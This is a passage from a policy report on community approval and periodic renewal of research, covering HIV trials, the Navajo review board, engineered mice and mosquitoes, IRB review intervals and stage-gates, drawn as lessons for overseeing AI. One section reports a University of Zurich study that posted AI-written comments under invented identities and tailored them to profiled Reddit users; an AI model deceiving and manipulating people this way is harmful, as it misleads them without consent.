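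Both sides had a point. Lange was right that a sponsor cannot satisfy an open-ended list of critics, but that is a reason to agree at the start on who decides. PATH's *Preventing Prevention Trial Failures* (2009), a case study by a global health organisation, drew on extensive interviews and concluded that no single version of events was the real story. In Cambodia, one union leader at first thought the trial sounded good. The prime minister decided for women who might have wanted to join as well as those who would have refused.

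Several later trials showed that tenofovir-based pills can prevent HIV, but two trials among African women found no benefit. In at least one of those two, few participants took the pills regularly. The Cambodian trial might have shown years earlier that the pills work, or it might have failed because participants didn't take them regularly. In March 2005 the union asked Hun Sen for a community committee to supervise the ethics of future trials. Two years later, the UN's AIDS programme and an advocacy group published guidelines on involving communities throughout HIV prevention trials, but the guidelines did not give communities a veto.

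### Evidence on outcomes and process

Community involvement seems to improve how researchers carry out studies, though the evidence comes mostly from the researchers themselves. Only 12 of the 60 studies that AHRQ reviewed had completed and evaluated an intervention, and only four of those were randomised trials. Eleven of the 12 reported that involvement had improved the intervention, eight reported that it had helped recruitment, and two reported better outcomes. AHRQ found little evidence that involvement weakened the science, but warned that involvement can make randomisation harder and attract unusually motivated participants.

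The largest body of evidence on outcomes is more encouraging. *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups* (O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) combined 131 controlled trials, 113 of them in the United States. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
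|---|---|---|
| Health behaviour, such as diet or smoking | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Physical health, such as weight or cholesterol | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
| Confidence in being able to change behaviour | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.65 |
| Health behaviour at a later follow-up (20 studies) | 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.34 |

An effect of 0.33 means the average person in an intervention with community engagement did better than about 63% of the comparison group. The improvement may not last, since the follow-up result is compatible with no effect. Results varied widely between trials, nearly half of which had a high risk of bias.

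Most of the trials also compared a whole programme with ordinary care or nothing, so engagement was only one of several differences. In the 13 studies where it was the only difference, the effect was almost the same, at 0.34. But engagement could mean only that a neighbour taught the same healthy-eating course a nurse would have taught. Programmes delivered by community members had an average effect of 0.47, compared with 0.32 where communities collaborated on the design and 0.25 where designers only consulted them. These differences could be due to chance.

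A newer analysis from poorer countries, *Use of community engagement interventions to improve child immunisation* (2022), found a smaller benefit. It estimated an effect of 0.11 on measles vaccination when communities helped to design the programme, but that figure came from only two studies.

None of this research tests a power to refuse. It covers programmes that went ahead, so it does not measure the harm a community avoids by stopping a study. The results support involving people in work they have accepted, but they provide little evidence about whether communities refuse the right projects.

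### The cost of deciding repeatedly

Community review can take a long time. For *Diné traditional medicine use and wellbeing among navajo adults*, a survey during the pandemic, the researchers obtained resolutions from two regional councils, 16 chapters and an association of traditional healers, as well as approval from the Navajo board and a university IRB. They submitted their manuscript in May 2024, and the Navajo board took eight months to approve it, although its guidelines give members one month to review a paper.

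Reviewers also have a heavy workload. A board that supervised 50 studies under the Navajo rules would receive about 200 quarterly reports a year and could also have to decide 50 continuation requests and review new applications and manuscripts. Navajo board meetings run from nine to five. Kahnawake's board relies on volunteers, and members of the Navajo genetics working group who already worked for the nation were to be reimbursed only for travel and other expenses.

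Nineteen of the studies in the AHRQ review shared funding with the community, which mostly spent it on staff. The review found no data on cost-effectiveness, so it could not determine whether the benefits were worth the money. Systematic data on fatigue and turnover among board members are also scarce. The Navajo genetics group's empty seats suggest that community members can be hard to recruit, and turnover can be abrupt even on an established board. At least six members of the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board have terms that end in January 2027, according to its membership list. Unless the nation reappoints some of them, the board will lose much of its knowledge of current studies in a single month, which staggered terms would prevent.

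### What a body needs in order to refuse

A community body needs its own legal authority to refuse research. The Navajo board gets its authority from the nation's research code, so a sponsor cannot dissolve it. The Phnom Penh union had no such authority and depended on a prime minister, who stopped the trial but could just as easily have restarted it. Authority is of little use, though, if the community does not know what researchers are doing. The Havasupai council had the power to refuse in 1990, but it received no routine reports of changes to the research.

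A board paid from a trial's budget loses its income if it stops the trial. The Navajo Department of Health supplies the Navajo board's staff instead. Communities without a government of their own could charge each applicant a fixed fee, whatever the board decides.

Reviewers also need experts who do not work for the researcher. The Navajo board includes doctors, a public health specialist and a bioethicist, and it can send a proposal to an outside consultant before deciding. In Phnom Penh, a woman from a supportive charity looked up tenofovir online and found alarming lists of side effects. The union's public statement described the side effects accurately but left out years of experience with the drug in people with HIV. An independent doctor could have explained how often the side effects occurred. The women might then have asked for less insurance or been more certain that they needed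 it.

Finally, the community must control something that the researcher still needs. The Navajo board can withhold access to participants at the start and permission to publish at the end. It is also the IRB for the Navajo Area Indian Health Service, so researchers need its approval to study patients at the service's federal clinics. The community's leverage shrinks as researchers get what they need, much as an AI lab needs a community's recordings less once it has trained on them.

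## Residents deciding on engineered mice and mosquitoes

Once scientists release a genetically engineered animal, everyone nearby has to live with it. Residents who object cannot opt out, whereas a tribe can refuse to give researchers its blood samples and a single member can refuse to join a study. Releasing a powerful AI model raises much the same problem. The technology is too new to have a track record, its effects reach people who never agreed to it, and the developer may be unable to undo the release. But somebody can count the residents of an island or a village, which isn't possible for the people a model affects, so any problems with getting local consent to engineered animals are likely to be worse for AI.

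Two projects have sought residents' agreement in stages. Mice Against Ticks has spent ten years consulting residents of two Massachusetts islands, Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, and has not released any mice. Target Malaria released mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso with local approval, and the national government ended the project 11 days later.

### From a public meeting to a possible town vote

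Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people catch from ticks. In the eastern United States, ticks usually pick it up from white-footed mice. About 15% of Nantucket's residents have had it, according to CBS News' *Scientists focus on genetically engineering mice to cut Lyme disease transmission*. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed giving the islands' mice genes for antibodies that block the infection, so that their descendants would be born immune.

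Esvelt's team took the idea to the islands before starting any experiments. In June 2016 it presented a range of designs to about 30 people at a Nantucket Board of Health meeting, and a month later to about 100 at a library on Martha's Vineyard (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, *Mice Against Ticks*, 2019). Esvelt set out the order of later decisions in an email published in WBUR's *Soon To Be Talk Of The Islands* (2016). The table combines that plan with the team's later accounts.

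| Decision | Who makes it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which immunity, and whose DNA | Residents and visitors at open meetings | Immunity to Lyme disease and, if possible, to ticks, using only white-footed mouse DNA |
| Where to test | Communities, with ecologists, regulators and the owners of small uninhabited islands | Researchers are surveying candidate islands |
| Whether to allow the test | Federal and state regulators | No trial yet |
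| Who judges the results | Independent scientists chosen by the communities | No results to judge |
| Whether to release mice on the two main islands | Island voters, as well as regulators | No vote yet |
| Whether to extend the method to the mainland | Each mainland community | Not under way |

The trial would compare an island that receives resistant mice with one that receives the same number of ordinary mice and one that receives none. The island with ordinary mice is included because adding thousands of animals could affect hawks or plants whatever genes the mice carry. If something went wrong, the team could trap the altered mice and bring in wild ones, which would be laborious but possible on a small island.

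### How residents narrowed the design

At the first meetings, the team asked for a show of hands on the type of immunity, and people strongly favoured protecting the mice against both Lyme disease and ticks. The team did not ask for a show of hands on the source of the DNA, but conversations afterwards suggested that a smaller majority wanted only DNA from white-footed mice, and the team adopted that as a rule.

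The rule excluded a gene drive. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, in some designs to nearly all, so an alteration can spread from a few animals through a whole population. The available drives use CRISPR, a gene-editing system from bacteria, so a mouse carrying one would contain foreign DNA.

Residents did not overturn a plan to use a gene drive, however. The team had already told them it would never build a drive that spreads without limit, because such a drive would reach the mainland. It offered a "daisy drive", designed to stop after a set number of generations, and Esvelt's 2016 email had reserved even that for the mainland. The rule probably had more effect on the laboratory work. Known antibodies from house mice or humans would have been quicker to use, but the team had to find new ones in white-footed mice, whose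 last common ancestor with the house mouse lived 25 million years ago.

Giving up the drive also means releasing far more animals. In WBUR's *One Step Closer To Making Mice That Fight Lyme, Scientists Ask Nantucket*, Esvelt estimated in 2017 that Nantucket has about 50,000 mice at the end of winter and would need up to 100,000 engineered ones. Suppose that each released mouse carries two copies of the new gene and breeds as successfully as a wild one. Two-thirds of the gene copies on the island would then be the new version, and a pup would lack it only by inheriting the old version from both parents. The share of pups with at least one new copy would be:

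1 − (1/3)² = 0.89

If only half the released mice lived to breed, the share would fall to 75%. Either share could reduce infection substantially, since one copy protects most mice in the laboratory.

Buchthal and colleagues thought residents preferred native DNA because they mistakenly believed that genes never move between distant species. At meetings, the team asked who had eaten beef in the past month, then explained that a quarter of the cow's genome came from snakes. They followed the preference anyway because they felt the environment belonged to the residents. This was easy in 2016, when there was no work to discard. In 2024, after eight years in the laboratory, the same request would have been much harder to accommodate, and the team would have had more reason to argue with it.

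The process was weak because so few people made the choice. Nantucket has about 14,000 year-round residents, but the people who came to the meetings were self-selected, and some were only visiting. A ballot or a randomly selected panel would have given the rule a firmer basis. Still, the open meetings produced useful information as well as preferences, because islanders raised possible ecological effects the researchers had not thought of.

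### A promise to leave

Esvelt told WBUR in 2017 that residents could stop the project at any time and that the team was "still committed to walking away if the community ever says no". He thought the world could use an example of researchers doing so. He made the same promise to CBS News years later.

The law requires approval from regulators, while the residents' veto depends on the team keeping its word. Scientists do sometimes stop voluntarily, as the British team behind SPICE did in 2012 with its balloon test, a climate-engineering experiment. But Esvelt's promise does not bind other laboratories or companies that might use the published method.

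It also lacks most of what a gate needs, since nobody has fixed the date of a vote, its wording or the majority required. In MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme*, Malcolm MacNab, then chairman of Nantucket's Board of Health, expected the decision to go to Town Meeting, where the island's registered voters vote on local business. He said the board could make a rational decision itself, but the project would fail unless the island accepted it. In Graziadei's *Plan For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket*, about six years into the project, MacNab was on a residents' committee weighing the proposal and thought only that some kind of community vote was likely.

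Even a Town Meeting vote would leave people out. Summer residents and tourists increase the islands' population about tenfold, and they get tick bites too, but they cannot vote there. Martha's Vineyard also has six towns, and mice cross town lines. If five towns agreed and one refused, either the five would impose altered mice on the sixth or the sixth would block a health measure for everyone. Buchthal and colleagues treat such questions as outside the scope of their 2019 paper, apart from expressing a wish to work with existing local institutions.

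Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and public policy, raised a different objection at a 2018 meeting on Martha's Vineyard. According to the MV Times, she said that scientists who take their ideas directly to residents bypass the public bodies that exist to weigh risks and benefits. Her objection applies less to the release itself, which regulators must approve whatever residents say, than to the early choices that shaped the mouse before any public body had examined it.

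A written agreement with the towns, like the one the Mirarr secured for Jabiluka, would fix several of these faults. It could name Town Meeting as the decision-maker and bind anyone who took over the project.

So far nobody has tested the promise. In October 2024 the team told Nantucket's Select Board that it had bred the first Lyme-resistant laboratory mice, and asked residents what they wanted a field trial to examine (Graziadei, *Proposal For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket*, 2024). *Non-invasive ovulation tracking enables genetic engineering in wild rodents* (Buchthal, Chory and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for engineering white-footed mice. In *Heritable immunization of mice against Lyme disease enables ecological disease prevention* (Buchthal, Chory and colleagues, 2026), the team exposed engineered house mice to infected ticks and then let uninfected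 ticks feed on them; four-fifths of the engineered mice passed on no infection. The team had not yet put an antibody gene into a white-footed mouse, and it noted that the deliberate release of an engineered mammal has no clear regulatory precedent. The islanders have influenced the project for a decade but have not yet made the most important decision, which is whether to allow a release.

### Target Malaria's stages

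Target Malaria, a research consortium led by Imperial College London with core funding from the Gates Foundation, began work in Burkina Faso in 2012. Its local partner was the Research Institute in Health Sciences (IRSS) in Bobo-Dioulasso. The consortium hopes eventually to use a gene drive against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and planned to get there in stages, each using insects whose altered genes last longer than those in the stage before.

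The first mosquitoes released, in the village of Bana in 2019, were sterile males, which could not pass on the alteration. The next were fertile males whose offspring are almost all male. Because only females bite, a shortage of females would reduce both malaria and the next generation of mosquitoes. These males carried no gene drive, so the alteration should become rarer over time. With a gene drive, it could spread indefinitely.

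Target Malaria sought collective agreement from each village, arguing that nobody could obtain consent from everyone affected by a mosquito release and that the individual consent required in medical research did not suit a public health measure. Buchthal and colleagues likewise consider the mice a matter for civic government. The argument is sound, but without individual consent, the collective procedure matters more. The Nantucket team posted videos of its early meetings online. But when Target Malaria (2025) announced that the villages had agreed to the latest release, it did not explain who had spoken for them or how they had decided.

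A 2018 commentary for Project Syndicate gives reasons to doubt an earlier agreement. The writer interviewed people in and around the test villages and found that leaders in the centre of Bana knew about the project and were hostile to outside questions. People on the outskirts knew much less, and Target Malaria was their only source of information. In nearby Nasso, local authorities had met the project's staff but still had concerns. Several people wanted the release halted until someone had investigated the risks. The interviews cannot show what most villagers thought, because they were not a survey and two activists accompanied the writer on the first trip. They do suggest that villagers lacked independent advice, as the sex workers of Phnom Penh had.

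### Eleven days in August

In July 2025 the national biosafety agency authorised a release of the fertile males. The environmental agency and a health research ethics committee also approved it. On 11 August researchers released about 16,000 of the insects in Souroukoudingan, a village near Bobo-Dioulasso.

A week later the authorities told the team to stop, and police searched the institute. According to meeting minutes cited in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025), scientists complained that officers had sealed their offices as crime scenes and searched people's pockets for mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry ended all the project's activities. Scientists killed the mosquitoes left in the laboratory, and a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

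The project, the government and the critics explain these events differently. Target Malaria says it had followed national law since 2012 and complied with its permits. According to APA News (2025), the ministry announced the closure and the destruction of samples but gave no reason in its statement. Kupferschmidt reports that the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research, and that a disinformation campaign had preceded the raid. T-invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) blames Russia for the project's end.

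Critics in Burkina Faso told APA News that a gene drive could wipe out a species, with unknown and possibly irreversible effects, and that the country should use safer methods. The African Centre for Biodiversity, a South African campaign group, published a statement by the Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnology Activities (2025) with an introduction alleging that the project had obtained consent through intimidation, fear and false promises, and had divided communities. The charge is serious, but the introduction gives no dates, witnesses or particular incidents. Target Malaria's unsupported assertion that the villages agreed does not refute it. Minutes of the village meetings, taken by someone independent of the project, would have helped settle the dispute.

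### When a village agrees and the state refuses

Souroukoudingan's agreement could not settle the matter for people elsewhere. According to a Project Syndicate commentary, high winds can carry mosquitoes hundreds of miles, so a single village is too small a group to decide on a gene drive, and a whole country might be too. The group that decides should therefore expand as each stage reaches further. Esvelt's 2016 plan did this, moving from island voters to mainland communities and finally to talks with Canada and Mexico. Developers can also limit the technology's spread to the communities that have agreed to it. Esvelt favoured the daisy drive partly because one community could use it without imposing it on its neighbours.

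A national government has some claim to overrule a village because it is also responsible for everyone outside it. Burkina Faso's government had a weaker claim than most, since it was military-led, according to The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row*, and no national vote had tested its view of public opinion. The biosafety agency that authorised the release works under the same ministry that ended the project six weeks later. If the ministry had learned something new in that time, it could have said so. The villages had no formal say in the reversal. Nakkazi (2025), in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*, reports that it also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were working on their own modified mosquitoes.

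Nantucket could face the same imbalance. Federal regulators could legally block a release of the mice that voters had approved, but only the team's promise would prevent a release that regulators had approved and voters had refused. A fairer rule would require both to approve each stage before it began and let them refuse only on grounds fixed in advance, although this would make approval harder to win.

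The project's plan called for releasing males without a gene drive before any with one, so Burkina Faso's government could still change its mind after the release. Spraying may have missed some of the males' larvae, but the altered gene should fade. The government's refusal came 11 days after the release, which might have been too late if the insects had carried a drive.

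## How often to renew: lessons from ethics review boards

Both engineered-animal projects required a new decision at each new stage, such as moving to a different kind of mosquito or a larger island. A project that runs for years without entering a new stage needs a fixed renewal date instead. US medical research has used such dates for decades.

The US government's syphilis study in Tuskegee, Alabama, shows why required reviews matter. In 1932 the Public Health Service began observing hundreds of Black men, some with syphilis, to record the course of the disease. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the researchers did not offer it to the men until a news report exposed the study in 1972. The study had been deceptive from the start and had no remaining justification once penicillin was available, yet no rule required anyone to decide whether to continue it. A panel of doctors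 reviewed the study in 1969, and all but one favoured leaving the men untreated. In 1974 Congress required institutions seeking federal money for research on people to set up institutional review boards (IRBs), according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

### What a yearly review involves

Institutional review boards (IRBs) follow the Common Rule, the regulations for most research on people that US federal agencies fund or conduct. The current version, the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires IRBs to review riskier studies at least once a year, and more often if the risk warrants it.

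For each review, the researcher normally reports how many people have joined and left, any injuries and complaints, changes to the study, interim findings and relevant new research. The board can renew its approval, require changes or refuse. It must give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher respond. Between reviews, it can suspend or end a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials can block a study the board has approved, but cannot approve one it has refused.

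If the board has not renewed its approval by the expiry date, the research must stop, even if the board caused the delay. Researchers may not recruit anyone, carry out study procedures or collect data. But people already in the study may continue if the board finds that this is in their best interests, for example because suddenly stopping an experimental drug might harm them. A reauthorization requirement for AI would need a similar exception for people who already depend on a system, but a broad exception would let the developer carry on as before.

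Under the Common Rule, certain events also trigger oversight. Researchers must promptly report unanticipated problems that put people at risk. They must get approval before changing a study, unless the change removes an immediate danger.

### A committee of experts

An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no connection to the institution, but it does not represent a community. A majority of members, including a non-scientist, must attend, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of five, two votes can therefore renew a study, even if the member from outside the institution is absent. The Navajo Nation's board is unusual because it is both an IRB and part of the community's own government.

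Under the Common Rule, boards also should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a chatbot experiment would consider the risks to participants, but not how chatbots might affect local jobs.

### The end of yearly review for low-risk studies

Until 2019, nearly every study that needed an IRB's approval also needed a yearly review. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* (Walch-Patterson, 2020) describes three levels of oversight. Exempt studies, such as many anonymous surveys, needed no continuing review. Studies of minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or a routine check-up, could go through an expedited process with as few as one reviewer. Riskier studies went to the full board.

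A revision that institutions had to follow from 21 January 2019 ended yearly review for most minimal-risk studies. It also ended yearly review for riskier studies once researchers were only analysing data or collecting results from patients' ordinary care. A board can still require yearly review but must record its reasons. Researchers must still report problems and seek approval for changes. HHS decided not to require even a yearly note confirming that a study was still running and had not changed.

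The official aim was to protect volunteers without burdening low-risk research with unnecessary administration. Walch-Patterson adds that regulators wanted to free boards' time for protecting people in research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, which require review at least yearly, according to *Overview of Continuing Review Activities and Required Reports* by WCG, a commercial IRB. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* (2022) proposed bringing parts of those rules into line with the revised Common Rule. HHS is now planning a further revision to reduce administrative work, according to Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026), a newsletter article critical of the plan.

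### What happened at the Veterans Affairs hospitals

The best evidence on the 2019 change comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest integrated health system. *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) analyses audits done at 107 to 109 of the department's research facilities between 2016 and 2024. Each year, the facilities' own compliance officers audited about a third of studies.

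| Measure | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Active studies that were exempt | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Audited studies that needed continuing review | 83.2% | 46.9% |
| Serious, unanticipated harms linked to research, per 100 audited studies | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Missing or unsigned consent forms | 29 of 89,024 | 84 of 71,724 |
| Missing permissions to use health information | 486 of 86,109 | 562 of 66,185 |
| Studies that continued while approval had lapsed | 0 of 3,162 | 2 of 1,501 |

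The revision reduced the number of reviews. The share of studies needing continuing review fell by 44%, and the exempt share rose by 259%.

The revision's effect on safety is harder to judge. The rate of serious harm appears to double, but it varied widely from year to year and was highest in 2018, before the revision. The combined rate was 0.61 harms per 100 audited studies in 2016–18 and 0.56 in 2020–24. Tsan found no significant trend in serious harm, but significant increases in missing consent, missing privacy permissions and work during lapses in approval. Tsan concluded that the revision was largely responsible for these increases and appeared to weaken protection.

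That conclusion is too strong. Rosenfeld (2025), in a published review of the paper, pointed out that the percentage increases rest on very few incidents and that the period includes the pandemic. Rosenfeld also suspected a different cause, the revision's requirement that studies with several sites use a single IRB, which may have shifted oversight work onto research teams. Tsan did not compare studies that lost their yearly review with similar ones that kept it, and a missing signature usually dates from the day a person joined the study, before any yearly review. The data show no sign that cutting reviews increased serious harm, but such harm is so rare that a modest increase could have gone unnoticed, and the boards could count only reported cases.

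Tsan proposes more auditing. Tsan told the journalist Kusterbeck that most serious, unanticipated harms caused by research come from researchers' mistakes or failure to follow the rules. Some researchers had continued studies that should have been suspended under their own approved plans. An auditor who checks the files might find such a violation, which a board could easily miss if it reads only the researcher's yearly report.

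### How little anyone knows about what reviews catch

The HHS inspector general found in several 1998 reports that institutional review boards (IRBs) were reviewing too much, too quickly and with too little expertise. Boards gave little attention to studies they had already approved. They relied mainly on researchers' paperwork and seldom watched how researchers obtained consent.

A yearly review can still give the board information it would otherwise not receive. *Continuing review comes once a year at least*, a notice from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, responds to researchers who wanted to skip the review because the board had just approved a change to their study. It explains that the yearly form collects information that requests for changes do not routinely include. A board that sees only one change at a time may never consider whether the study as a whole is still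 worthwhile.

Expiry dates also need enforcement. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, examined the committees that oversee animal research at Veterans Affairs facilities. Approvals lapsed in 5.6% of cases in 2011 and 2.7% in 2015. Researchers kept working during 47% of lapses in 2012 and 7% in 2015. The Department of Veterans Affairs had begun collecting these figures in 2011, which may have helped. In the department's research on people, auditors found only 12 studies that continued during a lapse over eight years, not counting 2019, when the rules changed.

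Federal regulators do little to check the boards. The United States has about 2,300 IRBs. The HHS office responsible for human research aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. At that combined rate, inspecting every board once would take about 17 years. In 2009 GAO reported that one of three independent boards it had contacted undercover had approved a plan for testing a fictitious medical device.

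The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2023 that neither federal agency that oversees ethics review boards had assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because nobody had agreed on how to measure it. The Department of Health and Human Services then held meetings with experts, and GAO closed its recommendation on the issue, although the department had adopted no new measures. Nobody publishes a national count of how often yearly reviews lead boards to change or stop studies. Boards' minutes could help produce one, because they must record votes and the reasons for requiring changes. Whoever runs a community's reauthorization reviews should publish from the start how often those reviews change or stop projects.

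### Committees that see the results early

Large clinical trials often also have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who examine results while the trial is running. Unlike the IRB, the committee can usually see which patients received which treatment. It can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision.

Such a committee stopped a common treatment from killing more people. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this, and its committee recommended stopping two of the drugs in April 1989. In the end, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The trial ran at more than two dozen centres, so a typical centre had three or four deaths among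 people who were already ill. A local IRB reviewing those deaths could not have identified the drugs as the cause.

Towns that host similar data centres, or clinics that use the same AI tool, could face the same difficulty. Each might see only a few incidents that look like bad luck. Somebody needs to combine the records across sites and give each community the results before it votes.

Monitoring committees have also had to guard against false alarms from checking too often. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing ten times as the data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. Committees therefore demand stronger evidence at early checks. Under one common rule, they stop a trial early only if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 tests. Many committees will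 stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because continuing a harmful trial injures people.

### An AI experiment that changed after its review

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. It had about 3.8 million members when researchers at the University of Zurich used it to test how persuasive AI can be. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments under invented identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI-written comments, and its members did not know they were in an experiment.

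A faculty ethics committee considered the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their method better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, so the committee could not block the study.

The forum's moderators later said that the researchers had changed the design after this review. The original plan used arguments based on values, but the researchers then began tailoring comments to individual users, with an AI model guessing each person's age, sex, politics and other traits from their past posts. They did not consult the committee before the change.

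Under the Common Rule, researchers would have needed approval for such a change, but only they knew about it. A trigger that depends on the developer's report fails if the developer considers a change a minor improvement or chooses not to mention it. A yearly review would not have helped either, because it would have been due in April 2025, a month after the experiment ended.

The researchers first told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, asked it to prevent publication and said they would have refused permission if asked. The university warned the lead researcher but at first declined to block publication, because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. In late April the moderators told the forum's members. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish. The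 university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and that researchers would consult online communities beforehand.

The moderators were unelected volunteers, but they had written rules and could remove accounts and contact everyone on the forum. They could have acted in November if they had known about the experiment. A trigger should therefore not depend on the developer alone. The agreement can list the changes that require a new decision, such as profiling individuals, and can give an independent auditor or the community's representatives the power to call a review.

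### Working out the interval

If a harm begins at a random time, the next review is on average half an interval away, which is six months with yearly reviews. More frequent reviews shorten this delay but give a community more chances to stop a sound project by mistake. The table assumes that the community has a 5% chance of refusing a sound project at each review, and that each decision is independent of the others.

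| Time between reviews | Average wait before a review | Renewals in ten years | Chance of at least one mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.5 months | 40 | 87% |
| Six months | 3 months | 20 | 64% |
| One year | 6 months | 10 | 40% |
| Two years | 12 months | 5 | 23% |
| Five years | 30 months | 2 | 10% |

If each yearly review has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real risk is probably lower, because many of the same people vote each time, and those who judged a project correctly last year are likely to do so again.

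The risk of a mistaken refusal falls much further if a refusal pauses the project and becomes final only when a separate panel agrees. If the panel makes its mistakes independently, the risk falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, at each renewal, and to about 2.5% over ten renewals. But if each body recognises a harmful project 80% of the time, the two together will stop it only 64% of the time. The Common Rule has a milder safeguard of this kind. In its expedited process, a reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can refuse it.

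The quality of a review matters as much as its frequency. If reviewers notice only half of the harms under way at each yearly review, the average harm lasts 18 months before anyone finds it. Equally poor reviews every six months would reduce this to nine months, but a yearly review that found every harm would reduce it to six. A community with a limited budget may therefore do better to pay for one proper audit a year than for two reviews of the developer's own report.

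A simple model combines these costs. Suppose that a review costs 1 unit, including staff time and the expected loss from mistaken refusals. Each year there is a 10% chance that a harm begins, and the harm costs 20 units a year until a review catches it. If there are *T* years between reviews, the average yearly cost is approximately:

1/*T* + (0.1 × 20 × *T*/2) = 1/*T* + *T*

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the cost of undetected harm. The total is lowest, at 2, when *T* is one year. At six months or two years it is 2.5, so a community does not need to find the exact interval. At three months or four years it is 4.25, more than double the minimum.

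In general, the best interval between reviews is √(2*c*/*rh*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *r* is the yearly chance that a harm begins and *h* is the harm's cost per year. Because of the square root, a project four times as risky needs reviews only twice as often. If one project needs a review every year, another with a hundredth of the risk needs one every ten years. This supports the decision to stop reviewing minimal-risk studies every year, if boards have judged the risk correctly.

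When certain events trigger extra reviews, scheduled renewals can be further apart. In the example, if the triggered reviews immediately reveal three-quarters of the harms, the best interval for catching the rest is two years, and the total cost falls from 2 to 1, not counting the extra reviews. If the developer conceals half of the triggering events, these reviews catch only three-eighths of the harms, and the best interval falls to about 15 months.

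### Combining dates, triggers and risk

A risky project needs both renewal dates and triggers. A yearly review is a reasonable starting point, with an earlier one soon after launch, when people know least about the project. For low-risk projects, triggers and occasional audits may be enough. Reviewing everything yearly can overwhelm reviewers, as some cities have found with surveillance technology. The short yearly confirmation that HHS rejected would still be worth requiring, because it takes little effort and makes the developer state in writing that nothing has changed.

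Fast projects need limits based on activity as well as time. The Zurich researchers finished in about four months, so a limit of 100 comments before the first review would have protected the forum better than an annual review. IRBs can set a similar limit by approving a small number of volunteers and asking for a report before anyone else joins. Communities could require an AI developer to seek renewal after a system reaches a set number of users, or before it gets access to a new kind of data.

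The most important judgement is the level of risk, because it determines how often everyone else gets to decide on renewal. The University of Zurich considered the risks of its experiment minimal, but the forum's moderators did not. Under the Common Rule, a study that researchers and reviewers consider low-risk can avoid yearly review without its subjects having any say. In a community gate, the affected people should approve the risk level as well as the project, and should be able to raise it later if it proves too low.

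## What should stop a project: lessons from stage-gates

A review held at the right time can still approve a project that should end. In 1969, most of the doctors who reviewed the Tuskegee study supported continuing it. Companies make a less harmful version of this mistake when they keep paying for products that will never sell. Management researchers have studied the problem for half a century, and their best-known remedy is the stage-gate, which requires a decision to continue or stop before each stage of a project.

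### How a stage-gate works

Robert Cooper, a Canadian management professor, developed the stage-gate method in the 1980s. In its standard form, a large project goes through five stages: a quick look at the idea, a detailed business case, development, testing and launch. Before each stage there is a gate, where a group of managers called gatekeepers decides whether to fund that stage. The company lists in advance the deliverables, meaning the documents and test results the team must bring to the gate, and the criteria for judging them, such as a minimum profit or a maximum failure rate.

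*Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) lists five decisions that gatekeepers can make. The last column of the table adapts each one to a community gate, where the project may already be running.

| Decision | In a company | In a community gate |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The team gets the money for the next stage and a date for the next gate | The project continues until the next vote |
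| Kill | All work and spending stop | The project closes and the developer repairs any damage |
| Hold | The project is good enough but must wait for time or money | A running project has to pause, or the hold amounts to a yes |
| Recycle | The team's evidence is missing or poor, so it must try again | The old approval should not continue in the meantime, or poor evidence buys time |
| Conditional go | The project continues if certain things happen | Somebody has to check, and the approval ends if they do not happen |

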